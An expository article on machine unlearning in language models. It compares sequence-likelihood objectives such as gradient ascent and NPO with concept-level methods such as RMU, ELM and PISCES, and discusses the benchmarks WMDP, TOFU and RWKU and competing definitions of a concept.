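# Concept-level erasure in language models: unlearning knowledge rather than specific texts

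## Unlearning and the objectives that lower the probability of given texts

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds some part of what it learned but keeps its other knowledge and abilities. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed the idea in 2015, and much of the early work dealt with classifiers and privacy. Large language models widened the problem. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and in doing so they pick up facts about private people, passages from copyrighted books, and technical knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

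In most unlearning methods for language models, a developer collects passages or questions that represent the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to give them a lower probability. Newer methods target the knowledge itself, however it is worded.

### What unlearning is for

The oldest reason for unlearning is privacy law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which require companies to delete personal information on request. A second reason is pressure from copyright holders. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

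For safety, developers mostly train a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often prompt it into answering anyway. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning protects more deeply, because a model without the hazardous knowledge has little to offer even when its refusals fail. But unlearning can also remove knowledge that defenders use, since much scientific knowledge is useful to both defenders and attackers. They therefore suggest that a developer could give the public the unlearned model and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

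Privacy requests usually specify the records to be unlearned, but safety requests specify a subject, such as virology, and nobody can list every document from which a model learned that subject. Xu and colleagues observe that an unlearning request for a language model need not correspond to any known part of the training data.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the cost of retraining

The classical definition assumes known records. It divides the training data $D$ into $D_f$, the part that the model should forget, and $D_r$, everything else. Exact unlearning requires the weights after unlearning to have the same probability distribution as the weights that training on $D_r$ alone would produce. The definition uses distributions because two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different weights.

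The sure way to meet this standard is to retrain from scratch without $D_f$. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, that means repeating the most expensive step in its production for every deletion request. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper variant, in which the developer splits the data into parts, saves checkpoints during training, and restarts from a checkpoint that was not trained on the part containing $D_f$. This helps only developers who planned for it before training. Retraining also requires finding the records to remove. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares the search for every text behind one fact to looking for a needle in a haystack, and outside researchers cannot see the training data of most openly released models.

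In practice, the two sets are defined more loosely. The forget set holds texts or questions that represent what a model should unlearn, and the retain set holds texts or questions on which its behaviour should stay the same. Both are samples, and the choice of sample affects the result. Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent (explained below) to try to make Llama 3 8B forget a famous person. They compared two forget sets, the person's Wikipedia description and a description that the model had written itself. Scores on questions about the person fell about equally, from 79.6 to 41.4 with the Wikipedia text and 41.9 with the model's own text. Scores on questions about closely related people and things fell from 90.7 to 68.1 with the Wikipedia text, but only to 79.0 with the model's own text. The researchers suspect that the Wikipedia pages contain a lot of irrelevant material, which the model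 also unlearns.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used fictional authors to compare an unlearned model with a properly retrained one. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models on all the pairs. The models then had to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the facts had entered only through fine-tuning, the researchers could produce a reference model not trained on those authors with little compute.

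They measure success in two steps. For each question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, adjusting for length. They use a paraphrase because the model has memorised the original wording and would favour it for that reason alone. They then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare these ratios between the unlearned model and the reference model. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", and a low value means the two models are easy to tell apart. None of the four baseline methods in the paper produced a model that was both useful and hard to distinguish from the reference.

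### Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ the text that follows it in the forget set, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$ after $x$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to make $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ small. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

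where $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}$ is the average over the forget set. The idea is to undo, roughly, the training steps that taught the model those texts.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term pushes the forget texts down and the second holds the retain texts up. (In TOFU the log-probabilities are averages per token, so that long answers do not dominate.)

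Gradient ascent keeps lowering a token's score long after the model has stopped producing that token. In both gradient ascent and ordinary training, the size of the gradient on the score of a token in the training text is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. The gradient therefore shrinks as ordinary training drives $p$ towards 1, but approaches its maximum size as gradient ascent drives $p$ towards 0. The loss that gradient ascent minimizes also has no lower bound, because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

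Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. On the easiest TOFU task, where the model must forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. Adding a retain term did not prevent this. Models trained this way for too long produce gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern in it.

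Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, changes the loss to

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient shows why it behaves better. For each example, it equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by the weight

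$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models are identical, $W$ is 1, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the text becomes less probable than it was, $W$ shrinks toward zero, and so does the example's contribution to the update. If training has halved the probability of each token in a 50-token passage, then with $\beta=0.1$ the weight is already down to about 0.06, whereas in gradient ascent it is still 1. With a smaller $\beta$, $W$ shrinks more slowly, and as $\beta\to 0$ NPO becomes gradient ascent.

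NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic-regression model, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. In experiments on training Llama 2 7B to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05 while keeping most of the model's usefulness.

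Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO are sequence-likelihood objectives, meaning training losses that lower the probability of the exact token sequences in a forget set. Rejection tuning instead fine-tunes the model to answer questions about the target with a refusal, such as "I do not know the answer". Refusal training can also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one response over another. In this case, the refusal is the preferred response and the model's original answer is the rejected one. NPO is DPO without the preferred response.

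### "1947" and "A"

What all these losses have in common is that they act on particular strings of tokens. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, have an example that shows why this may be a problem. Suppose that the forget set contains the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947". Treating each word as one token, the part of the gradient-ascent loss that follows the name is a sum of four terms:

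$$\begin{aligned}&\log\pi_\theta(\text{was}\mid\text{Stephen King})\\&+\log\pi_\theta(\text{born}\mid\text{Stephen King was})\\&+\log\pi_\theta(\text{in}\mid\text{Stephen King was born})\\&+\log\pi_\theta(\text{1947}\mid\text{Stephen King was born in}).\end{aligned}$$

Only the last term concerns the fact. The other three lower the probability of correct English, which is one reason Qiu and colleagues think simple objectives of this kind tend to damage a model's general ability.

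The same fact can be tested with a multiple-choice question about the year of King's birth that lists 1947 as option A and three other years as B, C and D. The correct response is the single token "A". The sum above does not include the probability of "A" after this question, so training does not directly lower it. The year is already in the prompt, so the model only has to recognise it. If "A" becomes less likely, that is a side effect of changes to weights that both tasks share.

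Suppose unlearning succeeds by its own standard, lowering the probability of "1947" after "Stephen King was born in" from 0.8 to 0.001. At least two different models fit that result. One has lost the connection between King and the year, so it chooses among the four options at chance. The other still has the connection but has learned to give the token "1947" a low probability in sentences of this shape, so it picks A as readily as before. The loss on the forget sentence can be the same for both models, and it does not favour the first over the second.

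Besides using multiple choice, Ye and colleagues ask models to spell out an answer character by character, which makes them produce different tokens from the ones that training suppressed. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse after a question, but a fill-in-the-blank sentence may not look enough like a question to trigger the refusal. The format gap is the difference in measured forgetting between two question formats that ask for the same fact, and all four text-based methods in their experiments had one.

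Adding multiple-choice questions to the forget set should help with questions in that format, but it does less against translations, riddles, or other formats an attacker might try after unlearning is finished. A language model does not keep a separate store for each format, so some forgetting should carry over from one to another, though only experiments can show how much.

### The MLP layer as a sum of vectors

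If the wording of a fact is a poor handle on it, the weights may offer a better one. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, a vector $\mathbf{x}$, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP computes

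$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=W_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{mlp}}}a_i\mathbf{v}_i .$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are weight matrices with $d_{\text{mlp}}$ rows each, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on one number at a time. The vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{out}}$. Its activation $a_i$ is a number that measures how well the input matches the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, call each $\mathbf{v}_i$ an MLP vector. The layer can therefore only add up the same fixed vectors, in proportions that depend on the input. Recent models often add a gate to the activations, which changes the proportions, but the output is still a sum of the same vectors.

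Researchers can partly read what an MLP vector contributes. To choose its next token, the model compares its final vector with a stored vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same comparison in the middle of the network. There, adding $a_i\mathbf{v}_i$ multiplies the probability of $w$, before rescaling, by $\exp(a_i\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$. Tokens for which $a_i\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ is positive become more likely, and the others become less likely. The factor $\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary for any MLP vector without running the model.

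Some of these rankings have a clear theme. One vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 top tokens of 120 randomly chosen GPT-2 vectors. The students could assign 37% of the tokens to a recognisable concept, against 16% for vectors of random numbers. In a second model the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The researchers believe that the true share of tokens that fit a concept is higher, because people find it hard to spot a pattern in a list of word fragments without context.

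This picture suggests that one could unlearn a concept without a list of sentences, by finding and altering the vectors that carry it. The change would affect the model's response to any prompt that activates those vectors, including multiple-choice questions. It would also affect whatever else the vectors do, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that one MLP vector often mixes several concepts, while one concept may be spread over many vectors.

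### The tests and the question

Work on these methods often uses three tests. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what someone would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A model that has unlearned this knowledge should do badly on the questions. Li and colleagues released WMDP together with RMU, an unlearning method that works on a model's internal activations.

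MMLU measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and a model should score about as well after unlearning as before. It remains a standard check in recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

In the RWKU benchmark, a model has to forget 200 famous people. Jin and colleagues test for remaining knowledge with 13,131 probes, which are fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions and adversarial prompts meant to draw it out. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. For example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

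WMDP and MMLU questions are both answered by choosing a letter. A method that only damaged a model's ability to pick letters would therefore look like successful forgetting on WMDP, and only the drop on MMLU would reveal the problem. A method that suppressed strings such as "1947" might barely change either score. RWKU covers more formats, but researchers choose which of them to report. *RepSelect* (2026), a paper on making unlearning harder to reverse, gives its RWKU robustness results for the fill-in-the-blank probes because these are closest in form to the unlearned passages. These results are a fair test of whether the passages are gone, but they can't show whether the forgetting extends to very different formats.

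Concept-level objectives may reach further, because each is a loss or weight edit that targets a body of knowledge the model holds, however it is worded. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the model itself to classify which content belongs to the unwanted concept, then makes that content less likely. Better forgetting alone would not prove the approach superior, since a model that answers "I don't know" to every question would also score perfectly on forgetting. Concept-level and sequence-likelihood objectives must therefore be compared at equal collateral damage, which is the loss of knowledge or ability that the unlearning was meant to leave alone. The comparison should test which kind of objective produces more forgetting when the questions come in new phrasings and formats.

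## What it means to make a concept the target

*Revisiting the Past* (2025) phrases the usual request for concept-level unlearning as "I do not want my model to generate content related to X". If X is Harry Potter, nearly everything is related to it somehow, including owls and Daniel Radcliffe's career. A method therefore needs a firmer rule for what belongs to X, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones.

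### Features, triplets and expert text

In their work on PISCES, a method for editing MLP weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat a concept as a group of features, examples or words that people can understand, that share some property, and that researchers can localize inside the model. A feature is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to one recognisable idea. They give Harry Potter, Sunday and guns as examples of concepts, and admit that concepts are hard to define precisely.

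Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, start from single facts. They write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). Many triplets together form a knowledge graph, with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. The concept of an entity $e$ is its node and all the edges that touch it:

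$$U_e=\{(s,r,o): s=e \ \text{or}\ o=e\}.$$

Let $M(x)$ be the model's answer to a prompt $x$, and let $g$ be a function that extracts the triplets from a text. Unlearning succeeds if, for every prompt $x$ and every triplet $\tau$ in $U_e$,

$$\tau\notin g(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \tau\notin g\big(x \,\Vert\, M(x)\big),$$

where $\Vert$ joins the prompt and the answer. In words, the model must never complete a fact about the target that the user has not already stated. If a user asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", the question and answer together contain a triplet that the question alone did not, so the model fails. Nobody can check every prompt. The researchers therefore test whether the model names the entity when given facts about it, and whether it supplies the facts when given the name.

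The third definition comes from ELM, Gandikota and colleagues' method, which uses the model's own classifications. The developer writes one prompt that introduces an expert on the subject and another that introduces a novice. A text counts as part of the concept to the extent that the model assigns it a higher probability after the expert prompt than after the novice prompt. Every text therefore gets a score, whereas a triplet is either in $U_e$ or outside it.

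*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as any set of facts picked out by a yes-or-no classifier that the user chooses. It openly avoids a more specific definition, but the other definitions also depend on a choice of classifier: a person reading lists of tokens, a match on an entity's name, or the model's own probabilities.

### Hard cases

The triplet definition easily separates Harry Potter from Prince Harry, since they are different nodes, but it also leaves out much of the Harry Potter world. The fact that Dumbledore was headmaster of Hogwarts does not mention Harry, so it lies outside $U_e$ and the model may keep it. That is fine if the request concerns one character, but far too narrow if a publisher wants the model to forget the novels. The fact that Daniel Radcliffe played Harry Potter lies inside $U_e$, although it is just as much a part of Radcliffe's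 biography.

With PISCES, the researcher recognises a Harry Potter feature by the tokens it promotes, and a token such as "Hogwarts" among them shows which Harry is meant. Harry Potter and Prince Harry are harder to separate in the embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token, because both names use the same token, "Harry". *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduces EMBER, which edits these vectors. It changes only the vectors of tokens that occur in a sample of sentences about the target and never in a sample of general Wikipedia sentences. EMBER can therefore edit "Harry" only if no other Harry happens to appear in the general sample. ELM should separate the two best, since a news story about the prince ought to be about equally probable whether or not its writer is an expert on Harry Potter.

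Baseball is nested within sport, which causes a different problem. A feature that looks like baseball may represent sport in general, and removing it would damage what the model knows about football. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give such a feature an alignment score of 0 when they rate how well the features they found match the concept. Their definition calls for a localizable group of features, which may not exist at the level of detail the request needs.

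PISCES works well on golf and baseball, for which it finds clear features, and worse on uranium, for which it doesn't. The model probably has a concept of uranium that the feature-finding tool missed, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they can erase only what the tool has captured. So whether a concept is "localizable" depends partly on the tools. The triplet definition covers facts such as uranium's atomic number, but Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work, and a safety request about uranium would mostly be about procedures.

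Even people disagree about where the boundary between virology and bioweapons lies, because the same laboratory protocol can serve a vaccine developer and an attacker. *ConceptGuard* (2026) is a benchmark that pairs harmful and harmless uses of 68 such dual-use concepts. Li and colleagues sort biological knowledge into three levels: general biology, which the model should keep; expert virology and other precursors of weapons work; and actual instructions for a weapon. Their WMDP questions cover the middle level, because publishing questions on the most dangerous one would help attackers. They hope that a model without the precursors will also lack the instructions. ELM's definition probably covers much of this middle level too, because a good virology paper reads more like the work of a bioweapons specialist than of someone who knows nothing about the subject.

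Exact unlearning, by retraining, removes the chosen records' influence, but somebody still has to decide which records make up the concept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that retraining therefore cannot guarantee that a concept is gone, using Spider-Man and an image generator as the example. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and retrain, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes would remain, and the new model might still draw something very like him. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove much that nobody wanted to remove.

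### The target and the data are separate choices

Discussions of concept-level unlearning often fail to distinguish how a method defines its target from which texts it uses. Methods combine the two in different ways.

| Method | What determines the target | What the method trains on or reads |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | The forget texts | The forget texts |
| RMU | A corpus on a topic | Biomedical papers, or passages from GitHub |
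| ELM | A pair of prompts, expert and novice | 5,000 passages on biosecurity, 1,000 on cybersecurity or 3,000 from the Harry Potter novels, each up to 700 characters |
| Triplet method | The name of an entity | Facts and descriptions that the model itself generates |
| EMBER | Embedding features that match the concept | 300 sentences on the target and 300 general ones |
| PISCES | Features whose promoted tokens match the concept | No forget texts for the edit |

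ELM defines its target with two short prompts, which determine how the model's predictions should change, but it also needs thousands of passages to determine where training applies that change. If no passage covers a particular piece of bioweapons knowledge, training can remove it only through weights shared with knowledge that the passages do cover.

The triplet method targets a concept, but its loss is ordinary gradient ascent or NPO on sentences that the model wrote, so it is still a sequence-likelihood objective. PISCES is the only method in the table that needs no forget texts. It still depends on data, because it uses sparse autoencoders, networks that other researchers have already trained to break a model's internal vectors into features. It also needs a person to check the selected features by hand.

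The same target can also have very different forget sets. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) compares three for Harry Potter: the novels in 8,401 chunks, a textbook-style set of 20,806 chunks, and its own synthetic set of 4,122. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), which has a language model write textbook-like forget texts for any subject, says the forget set "approximates the domain to be removed". Some forget sets can be better approximations than others, even when the objective is the same. In the test by Jin and colleagues, for instance, the model's own descriptions of famous people caused less collateral damage than Wikipedia's.

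More text does not necessarily improve the approximation. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) finds that, for both RMU and NPO, a randomly chosen part of the forget set can work about as well as all of it. The paper suggests that a few keywords account for most of the effect. If so, NPO already responds to something broader than the exact sequences in its loss, because it removes about as much knowledge of a subject when many of the passages are left out.

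### RMU, the intermediate case

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Li and colleagues designed it for cases where a developer has only a limited sample of the hazardous knowledge and no access to the test questions. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the vector that represents token $t$ at some chosen layer $\ell$ of the model in training, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model. Before training, the developer draws one random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. The loss is

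$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. The first term pushes the vector of every token in a forget text towards the same meaningless point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The second term holds the vectors of retain texts where they were. The constant $c$ sets how long the random vector is, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the retain term counts.

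Training changes only the MLP weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the researchers used layer 7 with $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$. For the larger Yi-34B, they used layer 15 with $c=300$ and $\alpha=350$.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain why this destroys the model's answers. Suppose training has succeeded, so that every token of a forget text has the vector $c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol\epsilon$ at layer $\ell$, with $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ a small random error. Write $G$ for everything the later layers do to turn that vector into a score for each possible next token, and $J$ for the matrix of its derivatives at $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Then the scores are approximately

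$$G(c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol\epsilon)\approx G(c\,\mathbf{u})+J\boldsymbol\epsilon .$$

The main term, $G(c\,\mathbf{u})$, is the same whatever the text was about, and the rest is noise. The later layers can no longer distinguish between questions on the subject, so the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers with little confidence.

The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ hardly matters. An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's, but Li and colleagues found that it worked by making the vectors longer, and that a random direction did equally well. Dang and colleagues found that vectors in the middle and later layers can already be longer than $c$, in which case the forget term fails to converge. Their Adaptive RMU fixes this by scaling the coefficient to the length of the activation vectors.

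RMU's loss does not depend on the probability of a particular next token, so it is not a sequence-likelihood objective. It also contains nothing specific to biology. The same formula is used for cybersecurity with a different corpus, and only the contrast between the forget set $D_f$ and the retain set $D_r$ defines the concept. For biosecurity, the forget set consisted of the PubMed papers from which experts had written the WMDP questions, and the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers had also prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but they left it out because RMU worked better when the two sets were very different, so that training on the retain set did not restore what training on the forget set had removed.

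In Zephyr-7B, that contrast in effect put the boundary around the whole subject of virology, not just the hazardous part. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, while accuracy on MMLU as a whole fell by only one point. College biology fell from 68.1% to 63.2%, but MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this sort of imprecision to perturbations that ignore which features a vector contains.

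But RMU's effect extends beyond its forget texts. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions from WMDP as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence of forgetting across a subject, though not across formats, since all the questions are multiple-choice.

### If "concept-level" is a matter of degree

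RMU and the results on partial forget sets suggest a scale, with objectives differing in how far their effect spreads from the texts they train on. Rinberg and colleagues offer a way to measure that spread. For a target concept $c$, a model $\theta$ and its unlearned version $\theta'$, they define

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big],$$

where $U$ is accuracy on questions about a concept and $d$ is the distance between two concepts in meaning. $R(x)$ is thus the average accuracy lost at distance $x$. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from those articles.

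All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B did the most damage near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the target grew, whereas gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. The effects of a text-based objective can therefore spread very widely, and they seem to have no sensible limit.

The researchers also found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on questions written from the nearest encyclopedia articles, which they take as a sign that the methods suppress surface phrasings. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the new questions ask about different facts. Their pipeline turns a question about how anthrax makes its toxin into the topic *Bacillus anthracis*, then writes new questions from the encyclopedia article on that topic. Many of the facts in those questions are harmless, and a precise method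 ought to spare them. Isolating the effect of wording would require asking for the same fact in different words.

If the objectives differ in degree, the label "concept-level" matters less than how far a method's forgetting reaches inside the target and how quickly it fades outside. A developer might also make a text-based method more concept-level just by giving it better texts. Comparisons would then have to give every method equally good data, and they often don't. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with RMU and ELM, they used each concept's Wikipedia entry as the forget set for the methods that needed one, whereas ELM's own experiments used thousands of passages. Some of PISCES's advantage could therefore come from the other methods' small forget sets.

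If the difference is instead one of kind, some failures of text-based objectives would persist however many passages were added. For example, a model might no longer write "1947" but still pick the option containing it. Researchers could test this by enlarging and varying the forget set for NPO, while leaving out the test format, and checking whether the format gap closes.

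## Training a model to predict like a novice: ELM

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the tokens in the forget texts without specifying what the model should predict instead. Another approach trains the model to make the predictions that somebody ignorant of the subject would make. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) obtains these predictions by prompting the original model to play an expert and a novice. It builds on an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter.

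### The generic prediction

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove knowledge of the novels from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train. They rejected gradient ascent partly because it makes the model worse at ordinary English. It can also replace one answer from the books with another. When the next word in a sentence should name one of Harry's two best friends, the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" for long enough just makes "Hermione" the most likely word.

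They wanted to know what a model that had not been trained on the novels would predict for each token in them. They call this the generic prediction and approximated it in two ways.

The first way begins by making the model worse, in a sense. They trained a copy of it further on the books, so that this "reinforced" model brings up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. Let $v_{\text{base}}$ be the list of scores that the original model gives to all possible next tokens, and $v_{\text{reinf}}$ the list from the reinforced copy. The generic scores are

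$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{base}}-\alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinf}}-v_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, set to 5. Tokens whose scores rose with the extra training lose five times the increase, and all others keep their old score.

Suppose Harry returns to class and sees somebody, and the original model scores "Ron" at 10, "Hermione" at 9 and "Sarah" at 7. If the reinforced model gives 12, 10.5 and 6, the generic scores are 0, 1.5 and 7, so "Sarah" ranks highest. But if the reinforced model has learned that Hermione is the person in this scene, and gives 9.8, 12 and 6, then "Ron" keeps its score of 10 and still ranks highest. The formula also achieves little where the original model already predicts the answer so strongly that more training barely changes its scores.

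The second way uses a dictionary. GPT-4 read passages of the books, listed expressions peculiar to them and proposed ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. The dictionary had about 1,500 terms. Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the translated text and trained it to make the same predictions on the untranslated text. With this training alone, a character called Harry would introduce himself as Jon. They fixed this by leaving repeated terms out of the loss and lowering the scores of replacements whose originals had already appeared.

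The final method combines the two, subtracting the reinforced model's increases from the predictions on the translated text. The top-scoring token at each position becomes the training label. Fine-tuning took about 150 steps and one GPU-hour. Afterwards, the model described a British actor, writer and director in response to "Who is Harry Potter?", and the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general benchmarks fell slightly, for example from 0.440 to 0.414 on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions.

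The method needed both the reinforced model and the dictionary. With the reinforced model alone, the familiarity score hardly fell. With the dictionary alone, it could fall as far as with both, but benchmark scores dropped more. Even with both, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult. Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to look for more remaining knowledge, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon argued that removing Harry Potter was harder than they had reported.

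A dictionary of replacement terms suits novels full of invented names. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that it would work as well for textbooks, which have fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. It also could not separate virology from bioweapons, because the two share most of their vocabulary.

### From Bayes' rule to a target distribution

ELM has no dictionary and no reinforced copy. Gandikota and colleagues use the model's own classifications instead. Let $c_-$ be the expert prompt and $c_+$ the novice prompt. For any text $X$, Bayes' rule gives

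$$P(c_-\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid c_-)\,P(c_-)}{P(X)},\qquad P(c_+\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid c_+)\,P(c_+)}{P(X)}.$$

The left-hand sides are the probabilities that an expert or a novice wrote $X$. Dividing the second equation by the first removes $P(X)$:

$$\frac{P(c_+\mid X)}{P(c_-\mid X)}=\frac{P(X\mid c_+)}{P(X\mid c_-)}\cdot\frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every text, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves the probability of the text after the novice prompt divided by its probability after the expert prompt, both of which a language model can compute. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which tests ELM among other methods, describes the two prompts as implicit class labels.

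The target is the original distribution, reweighted towards text that a novice would write:

$$P^*(X)\;\propto\;P(X)\left(\frac{P(X\mid c_+)}{P(X\mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the change, and at $\eta=0$ the target is the original model. Training applies the formula one token at a time. If $x$ is the text so far and $w$ a possible next token, then

$$\pi^*(w\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid c_+,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid c_-,x)}\right)^{\eta},$$

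with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ again the frozen original. (Rescaling at every token is an approximation. The exact next-token distribution under $P^*$ would also depend on how expert the rest of the text was likely to be after each choice of $w$.)

A token's new log score is its old log score plus $\eta$ times the amount by which its log probability is higher under the novice prompt than under the expert prompt. This closely resembles the formula for generic predictions, with the expert prompt in place of the reinforced model. Gandikota and colleagues trace the idea to classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow their prompts more closely. Gandikota had already used a version of it to erase concepts from image generators.

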